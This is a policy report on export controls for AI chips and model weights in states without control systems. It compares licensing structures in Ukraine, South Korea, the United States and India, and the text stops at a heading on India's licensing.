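# Export controls on AI chips and model weights in states that have no control system

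## What an export control system does and what a state without one lacks

Export controls are laws that govern which sensitive goods, software and technology may leave a state's territory, who may receive them and for what use. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Examples include industrial chemicals, machine tools, navigation equipment and, in recent years, the processors that train and run AI models. An export control system, which specialists often call a strategic trade control system, consists of the law and the means of carrying it out: a control list that defines the items by technical specification, an authority that grants or refuses licences, officers who check goods at the border, and penalties.

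Fewer than half of the world's states have an export control system that covers even nuclear trade, the oldest concern. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, found sufficiently comprehensive export legislation in 76 of the 200 countries and territories they examined. AI chips reach many more countries than that. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a chip that lawfully reaches a third country can be resold there. Whether anyone can stop the resale depends on that country's own law or on how far US law applies abroad.

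### Chips, clusters and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. Manufacturers mount several in a server, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep them running. The US Commerce Department restricted this memory too in December 2024, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank. The chip is the easy case for an export control officer because it is a physical object with measurable performance. The US uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations. A control list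 can set a TPP threshold, but officials then have to revisit it as ordinary products get faster.

A computing cluster is a large number of these chips, joined by fast network links so that they can work on a single task. The owner can rent out the cluster's computing power by the hour to remote customers. The chips clear customs once, when they are imported, but after that they may serve a different user every week without moving.

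Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards. Weights also don't fit clearly into the usual legal categories. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide to building control systems by academics, officials and company staff, describes software as programs, or sequences of instructions, and technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A file of learned numbers is arguably either or neither. A state that wants to control weights is better off naming them in its rules. The United States did so in a January 2025 rule that covered both AI chips and weights, according to the consultancy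 brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*, but it has since removed the control on weights.

### Forty servers in a state with a full system

Suppose a trading company has imported forty AI servers and found a buyer, a data-centre firm in another country. The sale is a re-export, and in a full export control system it needs the same care as an export of locally made goods.

The company first classifies the servers by checking whether they match an entry on the control list. Exporters are usually responsible for this because they know the product, but the licensing authority has to verify the result, which can require an engineer. Some states employ these engineers in a ministry or technical agency. According to the Chaudfontaine Group, South Korea gives the task to an outside body, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry. If the servers fall below the list's threshold, the company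 may still need a licence under a catch-all control, which applies to unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use.

The company then applies for a licence, naming the items, their classification number and the recipient. It attaches a technical description, an invoice and an end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the servers and for what. Officials first check that the file is complete. They then check whether the destination is under sanctions, whether the buyer is a distributor in a free trade zone or a firm with almost no public records, and whether the shipping route makes sense. They also ask whether the goods fit the technical and economic capacity of the receiving country. This check is useful for AI hardware, because an order for more servers than the buyer's site has electricity to run should raise suspicion. The trade ministry normally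 consults the defence and foreign ministries, customs and the intelligence services before it grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions.

At the border, a customs officer checks the shipment against the export licence. The customs code alone is not enough, because a computer's code does not show whether the machine exceeds a performance threshold. Some systems therefore require a "no licence required" certificate for a product that is not on the control list but shares a customs code with one that is. The officer can then hold a shipment that has neither a licence nor a certificate.

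The controls still apply after the goods have shipped. The exporter must keep records, often for five years, and may have to report that the goods arrived. If the end-user certificate allows it, inspectors can visit the data centre and count the servers. If they find only twelve of the forty, investigators can use the records to look into what happened, and the exporter risks a fine, the loss of its licences or prison for its managers. Many states are more lenient with a company that reports its own violation first.

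### The same servers where there is no system

In a state without an export control system, the exporter has no national list to consult, so it can classify its goods only under another country's law, if at all. No office takes licence applications, so no official collects an end-user certificate or checks the buyer. If the exporter truthfully declares forty computers, customs officers have no grounds to detain them. If the buyer is a shell company that sends the computers straight on, no local authority has a record of their promised use, and the exporter has probably committed no local offence unless someone lied on a form.

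Albright and colleagues describe how smuggling networks buying for weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea set up in countries with weak controls, name a false end user, tranship the goods (move them from one carrier to another on the way) and route payment through third countries. Their cases concern nuclear and missile parts, but the same method would work just as well for a chip buyer.

A state without a control list can do very little, because licences, customs checks and penalties all refer to the list. Inspections of foreign data centres matter less, because a state that never carries them out can still turn away a suspicious buyer before shipment.

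A state without a control system may also have less access to advanced technology. *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024), a manual financed by the European Union, argues that supplier governments release strategic items only when the receiving country can prevent their unauthorised re-export. The manual recommends using this economic argument to win over ministries and companies, so it is advocacy as well as description. The argument is still plausible, and probably the one most likely to persuade a government that has no weapons industry and few enemies.

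### Four conditions that pass for one

People who say that a country has no export control regime may mean any of four situations, each of which needs a different remedy.

The most obvious gap is **the lack of a law**. *Myanmar's Future STC System* (Phone Myint Naing, 2019) reports that, as of October 2019, Myanmar had a "negative list" of goods that traders could not import or export, but no control list, law or penalties for dual-use items. It did have ordinary trade licensing and some older statutes on nuclear material, pesticides and customs, and separate ministries licensed chemicals and biological products. None of these would have helped control the export of a server. A negative list bans an item whoever the buyer is, so a government that wants data centres will not put computers on it. A control list is meant to let most buyers have the item and stop a few.

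The EU held workshops on a dual-use law for Myanmar officials in 2017 and 2018, but Phone Myint Naing reports that progress after such assistance was difficult because officials lacked the background to use it, and that corruption also hindered enforcement. Morocco was the only country to join the group with comprehensive export laws between the 2021 and 2023 editions of the Peddling Peril Index, so Myanmar did not join it in that interval. Myanmar is also absent from the index's list of 67 leading scorers. Neither fact establishes what Myanmar's law contains in 2026.

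In other states, **a law exists but licensing does not work**. The Chaudfontaine Group distinguishes primary legislation, which usually sets the scope, powers and penalties, from secondary legislation, which contains the licensing procedures and the control list. A parliament can pass the primary legislation and leave a ministry to write the rest, which may take years. Until then, the exporter of the forty servers has no form to fill in, and no officer can classify a chip. Officials must either block the trade or allow it without a licence.

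A third possibility is a competent licensing office whose **list omits AI items**. This can happen unintentionally. Many states outside the EU have adopted its control list, which Michel and colleagues call the de facto international standard. That list incorporates what the four multilateral regimes have agreed. The regimes are informal groups of supplier states that choose their own members and decide by consensus. A state that copies the list therefore controls AI chips only to the extent that the regimes or the EU had agreed to list them by the date of the copy. Catch-all controls can cover some items before they are listed. European authorities first controlled quantum technology case by case in this way, and the EU then listed it. But a catch-all applies only if there is a prohibited purpose, typically a link to weapons of mass destruction or to a military user. It may not apply if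 the firm that ends up with diverted servers uses them to train a commercial chatbot.

Finally, a state may **control goods but not electronic transfers or rented computing**. Its officers would stop the forty servers but miss an upload of model weights. A law can cover uploads by defining exports as the Chaudfontaine Group does, to include emailed files and data on a cloud server that people abroad can open. Rented computing is harder to cover, because a foreign customer who rents time on a cluster receives no chip and perhaps no controlled technology, only the results of a computation. The Group's list of activities that a system may cover includes export, transit, brokering, technical assistance and finance, but not remote access to computing power. The list ends with an open-ended heading, "other services", but the examples given are services such as transport, insurance and storage.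 A new law could therefore follow the best current guidance in full and still not cover rented computing.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state, whether or not it has joined a regime, to "take and enforce effective measures" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding obligations. It acted partly because of the discovery of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had contributed to nuclear programmes in Iran, Libya and North Korea. For trade, the resolution requires controls on export, transit, transhipment and re-export, and on the related financing and transport. States must also have laws that prevent companies and individuals from contributing to proliferation. Import controls and controls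 on domestic sales are optional.

On Phone Myint Naing's account, Myanmar in 2019 was not meeting a binding obligation, regardless of one's views on AI. But a state without controls on AI chips is not necessarily in breach. The controls must cover "related materials", which a footnote to the resolution, as Michel and colleagues quote it, defines by two tests. The item must appear in a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement or on a national control list, and it must be something that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the three kinds of weapon or their delivery systems. Most of the reasons governments give for controlling AI chips, such as conventional military power, surveillance or a lead in technology, fall outside the second test.

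A lawyer could argue that the resolution covers some AI chips. Powerful computers can help to simulate a warhead, and "could be used" is easy to satisfy, so a chip that a regime or the state itself has listed arguably meets both tests. But the resolution would cover such chips only as possible aids to weapons of mass destruction, and it does not require any state to list them, since it contains no list of items. The argument would be even weaker for model weights, unless the model were of real use to someone designing such a weapon.

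It is hard to tell from states' reports what they have done to implement the resolution. The Security Council's 1540 Committee keeps a matrix for each country, with entries on export, re-export, transit, transhipment and finance. The matrices contain much self-reported information, and when Albright and colleagues used them, they generally confirmed the declared features of each law in the original documents. They conclude that states still under-implement the resolution and its successors, and note that no international body is responsible for judging whether national controls work. A completed matrix is evidence that a law exists, but it does not show whether anyone has ever refused a licence under it.

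### How the Peddling Peril Index scores states

The Peddling Peril Index is an outside assessment of national export control systems. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-profit that works mainly on nuclear proliferation, published the fourth edition in June 2024, using data gathered in 2022 and 2023. The index scores each country out of 1,300 points on 104 indicators in five groups. Enforcement and the prevention of proliferation financing (money for weapons programmes) are worth 400 points each, legislation and the ability to monitor trade 200 each, and international commitments 100.

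| Group of indicators | Points available | Average share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing proliferation financing | 400 | 30% |
| Enforcement | 400 | 42% |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| Monitoring and detecting trade | 200 | 54% |
| International commitment | 100 | 58% |

The average country scored 579 points, up from 546 in the 2021 edition. France came first with 1,083, and the lowest score was minus 188, which is possible because some indicators deduct points. Of the 200 countries and territories, 121 received less than half of the available points and 64 less than a third. States collected nearly two-thirds of the points for legislation but well under half of those for enforcement, which suggests that laws that do not fully work are common.

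Albright and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. They relied on public sources, so they had to leave out indicators that depend on unpublished government data, such as whether a licensing office can call on technical experts. They did not visit the countries or send out questionnaires, but they interviewed experts with knowledge of more than 60 of them. They based part of the score on their own judgement, and they warn that even a high ranking does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

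The index is good evidence that weak systems are common, but much poorer evidence of how well any one state controls AI chips. Its indicators mainly concern nuclear trade, and its test for comprehensive export legislation is whether the law covers nuclear items and nuclear-related dual-use items. Singapore ranks 5th, the United Arab Emirates 36th and Malaysia 40th, all in the top cluster of scores, but these ranks are almost no help in judging whether the three states could have stopped forty AI servers in 2023. A middling score doesn't prove that a state has a working export law either. Legislation accounts for only 200 of the 1,300 points, so a state can pass the halfway mark through its bank supervision, customs service and treaty memberships.

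### In what order to build

No treaty or regime prescribes how to set up a control system, as Michel and colleagues stress. The manuals offer sequences all the same. The Chaudfontaine Group, whose guide is the most recent, would have a government first settle why it wants controls at all. The work then runs roughly like this:

1. Set a national policy, name a lead agency or a coordinating body, and secure money for the long term.
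2. Consult the companies, shippers, brokers and universities that will have to comply.
3. Draft the law and the by-laws, with a procedure that lets officials update the control list quickly.
4. Train customs officers, licensing staff, judges and investigators, and explain the rules to exporters.
5. Open licensing, with agreed criteria and a way for ministries to share information.
6. Enforce, through customs checks, inspections after shipment, investigations and prosecutions.

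The Group adds that its design steps need not come "in consecutive order". Michel and colleagues start with the scope of control, covering first items and then activities, before turning to agencies and licences. Myanmar's Commerce Ministry likewise prioritised working out which goods were dual-use. Drawing on guidelines from CSCAP, a regional security council, Phone Myint Naing lists legislation, licensing, enforcement, relations with industry and outside assistance as necessary. He recommends a focal agency for licensing and enforcement as the starting point for relations with industry.

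The manuals give less guidance on what a poor or hurried government could leave for later. Michel and colleagues write that the main demand on the state is officials' time, but also that taking part in strategic trade under these rules requires a very high level of expertise, which a new entrant lacks. Copying a control list reduces the expertise needed, since the regimes' experts have already done the technical work, but the government still needs someone who can tell whether a particular server is on the list.

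The example of the forty servers suggests that a state first needs, at a minimum, a legal power to stop the goods, a list that includes them, and at least one office that can approve or refuse exports within a reasonable time. Inspections abroad and elaborate compliance programmes can come later. This minimum has to change for rented computing and model weights, because those transactions never reach a border post. The state would have to place its check with the data-centre operator or the company that holds the file.

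## Ukraine and South Korea: one licensing agency or several

A government that starts licensing exports has to decide whether one office or several ministries will issue the licences. Ukraine made a single service responsible for licensing both arms and dual-use goods, and later set an interagency commission above it. South Korea divided licensing among three authorities by type of item. Both countries took more than a decade to get from their first rules to a complete system. Far more has been documented about failures in Ukraine's system than in South Korea's, so the comparison is uneven.

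### Ukraine after 1991

At independence Ukraine had more than 1,800 defence enterprises, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and no export control system. The figures come from Tamotsu Aoi's *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (2016), a survey by an adviser at the Japanese trading house Mitsui. The home market was small and the state placed few defence orders, so the factories looked for buyers abroad. Underfunded research institutes had a similar motive to sell their knowledge. A commercial centre under the Ministry of Defence freely sold surplus Soviet weapons to foreign countries.

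Ukraine's parliament adopted a foreign trade law in April 1991, before independence, that limited arms exports to companies with Cabinet authorisation. In early 1992, a presidential decree and a Cabinet resolution set up the first body to judge particular exports, an expert commission under the minister for engineering, the military-industrial complex and conversion. The minister who had to keep the arms factories in business therefore also oversaw decisions about their exports. A year later, the Cabinet put a vice prime minister in charge and added a technical committee to prepare the cases. A decree of 28 December 1996 turned this committee into the State Service for Export Control, which still issues the licences. This history comes from the service's own chapter in the manual by Michel and colleagues. Aoi dates the service to 1993, probably because he counts the committee.

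Licensing did not amount to control in these years. Aoi reports that at the end of 1996 the authorities arrested a senior official of the foreign trade ministry for taking bribes to license sensitive exports. A parliamentary committee found that arms sales had gone unchecked from 1992 to 1996. It also counted 6,500 licences for arms and related equipment between 1994 and 1997, for sales worth $760 million to forty countries. Licensed exporters often sold below the market price. *Challenges Facing Arms Export Control in Ukraine and the Russian Federation* (2012), a report by the Center for Army, Conversion and Disarmament Studies, a Ukrainian think tank, attributes the low prices to corruption.

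The United States had spent about $14 million on the system by 2001. Recipients included customs, the border service and the export control service. American officials helped with electronic licensing, enforcement and drafting a new law. In 1998 American experts judged the system 83 per cent compliant with Western standards.

Such a score guarantees little. Some of Ukraine's Kh-55 cruise missiles, for example, ended up in China and Iran. Ukraine's foreign ministry insisted that the country had not exported them and that smugglers had diverted them on the way to Russia. If so, the checks on transport and delivery failed, not the licensing office. But the Security Service did uncover 36 illegal acts in the arms and military technology trade in 2002, many of them attempts to pass on sensitive knowledge. The Center for Army, Conversion and Disarmament Studies also thinks the system proved its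 worth that year, during the controversy over an alleged sale of Kolchuga surveillance systems to Iraq.

Ukraine passed its current framework law in February 2003, after years of redrafting. It covers arms, dual-use goods, brokering, technical assistance, electronic transfers and suspicious exports of unlisted items. A 2004 procedure set out how dual-use goods are licensed, with a single list that now follows the EU's. The 1540 Committee (2026) still cites both in its matrix for Ukraine. Aoi lists an earlier export control law of June 1996, but that law followed more than four years of licensing by decree. Ukraine therefore had a licensing office before it had a law. The manuals put the law first, and the scandals of the 1990s are a fair argument for that order.

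### South Korea after 1987

South Korea adopted export controls because the United States pressed it to. COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc, had paid little attention to South Korean exports for most of the Cold War. The country made few of the products on COCOM's list and did not want to trade with communist states. By the 1980s it was making high-technology goods, and its exporters wanted customers in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. In a 1987 memorandum with the United States, South Korea agreed to stop unauthorised exports of COCOM-listed items to communist countries. The government then wrote export controls into its Foreign Trade Act.

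South Korea was slow to implement the memorandum. According to Aoi, it set up a system of import certificates and delivery checks but did not operate the system until 1990. The minister of commerce gained the power to require export permits in 1992, and a plan for the licensing authorities followed in 1993. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes the incomplete implementation to conflicting domestic and international pressures. These pressures probably conflicted because exporters wanted the markets that the memorandum closed. COCOM dissolved in 1994, and the memorandum lost its original purpose.

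South Korea added the parts that make its system usable after it had joined most of today's regimes. It introduced a catch-all control in 2003 and an online licensing and information system called Yestrade in 2005. In 2007 it founded the Korea Strategic Trade Institute to help companies understand and comply with the rules. In 2008 it adopted the EU's numbering for controlled items, so an exporter with European customers could use the same classification under both systems.

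SIPRI dates the acceleration to 2007 and judges that South Korea has now implemented its controls successfully. By its account, the controls were a concession to an ally in 1987, but the government later came to believe that following international rules promotes trade by protecting its trading companies from illegal exports. That motive doesn't depend on continued pressure from an ally, which may be why the later reforms lasted.

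### One application in Kyiv

Suppose the trading company with forty AI servers is in Kyiv and the servers are on the control list. The company registers with the export control service, which first examines the goods to identify them. This can take up to 60 days, according to Andrii Minakov of the firm Inkompas, quoted by the Ukrainian news agency УНН in *Экспорт оборонной продукции открыли*.

The company then applies for the licence and attaches original documents that guarantee how the buyer will use the goods. If anything is missing, the service sets the application aside and tells the company within three days. Otherwise it checks the declared use and the end user, and has 30 days to decide on a dual-use licence.

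That limit does not apply when other agencies have to agree. Depending on the goods, the service consults the Security Service, the space agency, the nuclear inspectorate or the agency for special communications and information protection. For servers, it seems most likely to consult the last of these. If the destination is under a partial embargo or a similar restriction, the case also goes to the Interdepartmental Commission on Military-Technical Cooperation and Export Control, which works under the National Security and Defence Council.

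The president appoints the commission's members, and a deputy secretary of the Council chairs it. LB.ua's *Зеленський затвердив склад Міжвідомчої комісії з питань військово-технічного співробітництва та експортного контролю* (2026) lists members from the defence, foreign, economy and justice ministries, the intelligence and law enforcement agencies, customs, parliament and the president's office. It also lists the state arms company, Ukrainian Defence Industry, which sells weapons and so has a seat on the body that approves weapons sales.

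If the service refuses the licence, it must tell the company why within three days, and the company can go to court. Article 55 of the constitution allows challenges to a state body's failure to act as well as to its decisions. Going to court gives the company some protection against a bad refusal, but much less against a commission that does not meet, because the buyer will probably have gone elsewhere by the time a judge rules.

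### The same application in Seoul

An exporter in South Korea must first find out which agency licenses its goods. The trade ministry licenses dual-use goods, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration licenses arms, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission licenses nuclear items. The government lists controlled items in a public notice, which it updates every year to follow the international export control regimes. Ordinary AI servers, if they are on the list, are dual-use goods, so the company applies to the trade ministry. If it cannot classify its servers, it can ask the state's specialist institute for help.

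The trade ministry then decides. It may ask the defence or nuclear authority for an opinion, but neither issues the licence for a commercial server. The authorities are more likely to disagree about classification than about the sale itself. For example, either the trade ministry or the arms authority could plausibly be responsible for licensing a server hardened for use in a military radar. Until someone settles which one is responsible, the company doesn't know where to apply. A company that is refused a licence can file an administrative appeal and then sue, under the general law that governs other official decisions.

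The number of agencies that can block a licence matters more than the number that issue them. Ukraine formally has one licensing agency and South Korea has three, but a company in Kyiv may need the agreement of more bodies to sell its servers than a company in Seoul.

### What a single decision-maker improves

The usual argument for a single licensing agency is speed, and Ukraine's commission is the best evidence for it. The commission stopped working in March 2010. The Center for Army, Conversion and Disarmament Studies reports that a great many applications then went unconsidered and that the delay blocked contracts worth millions. In November 2010 the government gave the cases to a lower-ranking council attached to the export control service. Processing then resumed, although the council still needed written agreement from every agency concerned.

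Exports were delayed again during the war. In February 2026 the commission held its first meeting in eight months and approved the first wartime arms exports, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian Arms Producers Receive First Wartime Export Licenses* (2026). Some dual-use exports had also been waiting. *Ukraine Launches Controlled Arms Exports* (2026), a note from the law-firm network World Law Group, says that certain categories could not be exported without the commission's approval. Part of the delay was political, because selling weapons abroad during a war was a sensitive decision. A single agency would have had to wait for that decision too.

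Once the commission was meeting, it dealt with cases quickly. Between February and early October 2026 it held about 11 meetings, considered more than 400 applications and approved over 90 per cent, and about 80 were still waiting. Its chairman told LB.ua that it had been handling 40 to 50 at each meeting, so two meetings would clear the queue, and the delay came mainly from waiting for meetings to be held. Most applications concerned components, repairs or warranty service, according to UA.NEWS's *NSDC approved more than 20 applications for export of finished Ukrainian weapons*, so the high approval rate does not prove that the commission was lax. But with 17 members and 40 cases on the agenda, it cannot have examined many of them closely. The staff of the service and the agencies must do most of the scrutiny beforehand.

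The government tried to shorten the process in July 2026 with a wartime procedure that sets a 30-day limit and exempts exports to certain partner countries from the commission's approval. The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Ukraine introduces new export control procedures* still lists five reviewing bodies: the export control service, the defence ministry, the Security Service and two intelligence agencies. Minakov adds the 60 days of preliminary examination to the new 30-day limit and gets 90 days, about what companies faced before.

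In practice the wait has been longer. An industry association told LB.ua that nobody had received a permit under the procedure by August. In October manufacturers were still waiting for the defence ministry's list of items too critical to sell abroad. They also complained about a fee of 20 to 30 per cent of the contract's value. Merging the licensing bodies would not have solved either problem.

A different reform from January 2026 looks more promising. Where a treaty names the goods, the exporters and the end users, the service examines the deal while officials are still drafting the treaty, and then has only 15 days to issue each permit. The law firm Kinstellar's *Ukraine Simplifies Import/export Of Military And Dual-use Goods* (2026) describes the procedure, which saves time by reviewing deals earlier, without changing the number of agencies. Singapore, where customs decides and a minister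 hears appeals, asks exporters to apply just five working days before loading. This is consistent with the case for a single authority, but it is weak evidence because Singapore's administration has many other advantages.

The shortage of experts is a better argument for a single agency than speed is. Specialists have to identify an item before officials can decide where it may go, and Ukraine has struggled to find enough of them. The Business Ombudsman Council, which handles companies' complaints against the state, has recommended that Ukraine have licensed expert organisations for all types of dual-use goods. It has also recommended fining the managers responsible when the export control service misses its deadlines. Dividing licensing among three agencies would leave each with even fewer engineers. South Korea avoids this problem by keeping its specialists in one institute while several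 agencies make the licensing decisions.

A single agency also keeps one record of refusals. Where several authorities issue licences, a buyer refused nuclear equipment by one can try to order computers through another, which may never learn of the refusal. A shared database would fix this and cost much less than a merger, but only if officials enter their refusals in it.

Finally, one decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee of 17, in which any member can plausibly say that someone else wanted the refusal. The Center for Army, Conversion and Disarmament Studies observed that when Ukraine's commission stopped meeting and the service took over its cases, the service had more work but also bore more responsibility for the decisions.

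### What it puts at risk

Giving one office the power to decide creates an obvious risk of corruption, which is still a problem in Ukraine thirty years after the 1996 arrest. *Ukraine can export 2 billion in weapons* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) cites a defence ministry source who says that companies that come to an arrangement with the export control service get their permission, while others may have their goods removed from the list. The article also reports pressure on the service to block competitors' exports. The source is anonymous and these are allegations, but they fit the earlier record.

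More agencies do not obviously help, however. Olena Tregub of the anti-corruption group NAKO, another of the article's sources, said that commission members can also take bribes or extort them, because the process depends on each member. An exporter with an honest case may then have to pay several people. A second approval does protect against corruption when an exporter is trying to buy a licence it shouldn't get, since it has to corrupt both offices, but it also gives a second office the chance to extort honest exporters.

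Capture by an industry or a ministry is harder to detect because it need not involve breaking the law. Ukraine's first commission answered to the minister for the arms industry. Russia had a similar problem with its atomic energy ministry, Minatom, which had to rescue the nuclear industry and made exports its priority. The Center for Army, Conversion and Disarmament Studies describes how Minatom successfully lobbied for a decree allowing the supply of 58 tonnes of nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur plant, which displeased Russia's partners in the regimes. When the economics ministry took over dual-use licensing in 2000, Minatom still helped review nuclear cases, but its role became more balanced. Exporters now applied to one agency instead of several, and the process became much shorter. Having a single licensing agency reduced Minatom's influence in this case because that agency was a different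 ministry.

Russian critics still complained that the law was vague enough to let the economics ministry's export control department abuse its discretion. In 2004 the president moved export control again, to a service under the Ministry of Defence. Any ministry's main business will influence its licensing decisions. A defence ministry has the opposite bias from an industry ministry and may refuse harmless sales, because it gets no credit for trade and all of the blame for a leak.

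The loss of specialist knowledge seems the weakest objection to a single agency, because a government can take advice from specialists without giving them a veto. A trade official can't judge reactor parts, and South Korea leaves those to its nuclear regulator, but Ukraine's service gets the same knowledge by consulting its nuclear inspectorate.

Enforcement records would be the best test of these arguments, but the few that exist are little help in comparing agency structures. The Russian service under the defence ministry inspected 230 organisations in 2010 and found 413 violations at 102 of them. It collected 212,000 roubles in fines, about $7,000 at the time. This single authority had broad powers and found many violations, but its fines were too small for exporters to notice. In Ukraine, the Security Service, which issues no export licences, uncovered the 36 cases of 2002. Good enforcement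 seems to depend more on investigators and penalties than on which agency issues licences.

### The American proposal of 2010

The United States divides licensing much as South Korea does. The Commerce Department, through BIS, licenses dual-use goods, the State Department licenses arms, and other bodies handle nuclear exports. In April 2010 Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, proposed a single agency to license both arms and dual-use goods. His plan also called for a single control list, a single body to coordinate enforcement and a single computer system. Gates argued that separate lists in separate departments confused companies and officials about who was responsible for what. He also wanted to control fewer items and guard them better.

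Creating the agency required an act of Congress. Aoi notes that legislators had been failing to agree on reform of the main dual-use export law since around 1990, and that the law lapsed in August 1994. In the meantime, presidents ran the controls under emergency powers. A bill to create a single agency would have been even harder to pass, because it would have taken authority from two departments and from the congressional committees that oversee them. The Obama administration put most of its effort into moving less sensitive military items from the State Department's list to Commerce's, which it could do by regulation. In 2018 Congress gave Commerce's controls a permanent legal basis but left arms licensing with the State Department.

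The proposal's failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea. Nobody tried it and found that it led to more diversion or worse decisions. The episode suggests that the choice is much easier to make at the start, when no department has a licensing office to defend.

The United States has also made licensing work with several agencies. Under a 1995 executive order, the Defense, State and Energy departments could review dual-use applications submitted to Commerce. Each had 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that stayed silent counted as having no objection. Disagreements went up through a series of committees, and any case still unresolved after 90 days went to the president. The important difference from Ukraine's commission is that Commerce could go ahead if the other departments did nothing, while in Ukraine the application waited.

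### Who should decide on AI chips

Officials who license AI chips have to judge technical claims about both the product and the buyer. They must decide whether a server's performance exceeds the threshold, and whether a chip that its maker has slowed down for export could run faster after a software change. They must also decide, for example, whether a firm that says it needs four thousand chips to run a customer-service model could use that many. Few people in government can answer these questions, and companies pay people with this expertise far more than ministries do, so a small state might manage to hire only three or four.

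That makes South Korea's technical institute the part most worth copying. A state building its first control system could put its few specialists in one unit that gives written opinions to whichever authorities issue licences. It could also arrange to borrow engineers from universities or another government for cases that are too hard for the unit. The unit should not issue licences itself. Anyone with the data sheet and a calculator can check its answers on performance, so a corrupt classification is fairly easy to expose. A corrupt judgement about whether a buyer is trustworthy is much harder to prove, so it is better to keep the two tasks apart.

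One office should make the licensing decision. AI chips fall mostly into a single category of dual-use goods, so even a state that divides licensing by type of item can arrange this without merging agencies. Choosing which ministry should house the office is harder. In a country that wants data centres, the ministry for trade or digital affairs may be trying to attract the same firms that apply for licences. Ukraine's arms industry minister had a similar conflict of interest in 1992. The defence, foreign and intelligence services therefore need a right to object within a fixed time, giving written reasons, and a named minister or small committee should settle disputes by a deadline.

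An intelligence service with no one who understands AI hardware may let its 30 days run out because it has nothing useful to say, and the licensing office may mistake its silence for reassurance. The American rule is still better than an open-ended wait, since silence removes an obstacle to the licence without granting it. But for a large order to an unfamiliar buyer, the office should have to get an answer, even if it takes a second month.

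## India: building a national system and joining the international regimes

India spent about twenty years building its control system and then joined three of the four international regimes, whereas South Korea joined most of them before it had a working system. India belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (missiles and other delivery systems), the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and many dual-use goods, including computers), but not to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It won its most valuable concessions from supplier states before it belonged to any regime, which should encourage a country that wants AI chips and has little chance of joining one soon.

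### The first control lists

India restricted exports of monazite and thorium nitrate in 1947, the year it became independent. Both are sources of thorium, a possible nuclear fuel. Prime Minister Nehru wanted the government to approve every such export and set its conditions, so India had a licensing rule for one sensitive material decades before it had a national export control system.

India's test of a nuclear device in May 1974 showed that a buyer could misuse nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes, as Alavi and Khamichonak note in *The EU Export Controls Regime* (2016). According to ThePrint (2017), seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded the next year by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India later applied to join the group.

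India started building a general export control system in the 1990s. It passed a foreign trade act in 1992, an interagency group began work on strategic exports in 1993, and in 1995 the government published a list of items that needed a licence. It issued the list under its ordinary trade policy, without a special export control law. A state with no control system could do the same if its trade law already lets officials restrict exports and punish violations.

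India gained no obvious benefit from the list. After it tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998, members of the regimes targeted it for export refusals, according to *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*. ThePrint dates India's change of attitude towards the regimes to these tests. India's attitude changed partly because it wanted other states to accept it as a responsible nuclear power.

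A second interagency group reviewed the controls in 1999, and the government then drew up the list that India still uses, SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026) dates it to 2001. The new list added biological agents, chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and items from the nuclear and missile regimes' lists, though it did not yet match those lists fully. In November 2001 President Bush and Prime Minister Vajpayee agreed that India would improve its controls and that the United States would only consider more cooperation on civil nuclear energy, space and high technology, without committing to it.

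### The law of 2005 and the waiver of 2008

India passed its weapons of mass destruction act in 2005, under American pressure. The act made it a crime to possess, export, re-export, tranship or broker materials for such weapons without authorisation, and it brought India into line with Resolution 1540. The act is also the basis for India's catch-all control, which the Directorate General of Foreign Trade can trigger by notifying an exporter of a risk. The control covers military use as well as weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The military coverage matters for AI chips because they seldom have an obvious link to a nuclear or chemical programme.

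In the same year India fully aligned the nuclear and missile parts of SCOMET with the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. It joined the missile regime more than a decade later and has never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

This time the gain was large. India and the United States negotiated a civil nuclear agreement, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver that let members sell it civilian nuclear fuel and technology, although it had nuclear weapons and had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). No other country in that position had such access. But the waiver gave India no say in the group's rules.

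The United States supported the waiver because it wanted India as a strategic partner against a rising China. India's better controls probably made it easier for Washington to defend the deal to other suppliers, but they were not why it wanted the deal. Few states can offer a similar partnership, so a good control list alone will not usually earn a state such a waiver.

In 2010 India amended its foreign trade act to add a chapter on controls over specified goods, services and technology. When President Obama visited that November, India promised to strengthen its system further and said it wanted to join all four regimes. The United States then relaxed its restrictions and began to treat India as an allied country in its dual-use rules. It relaxed them again in 2015, when India still belonged to none of the regimes.

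### How India licenses an export

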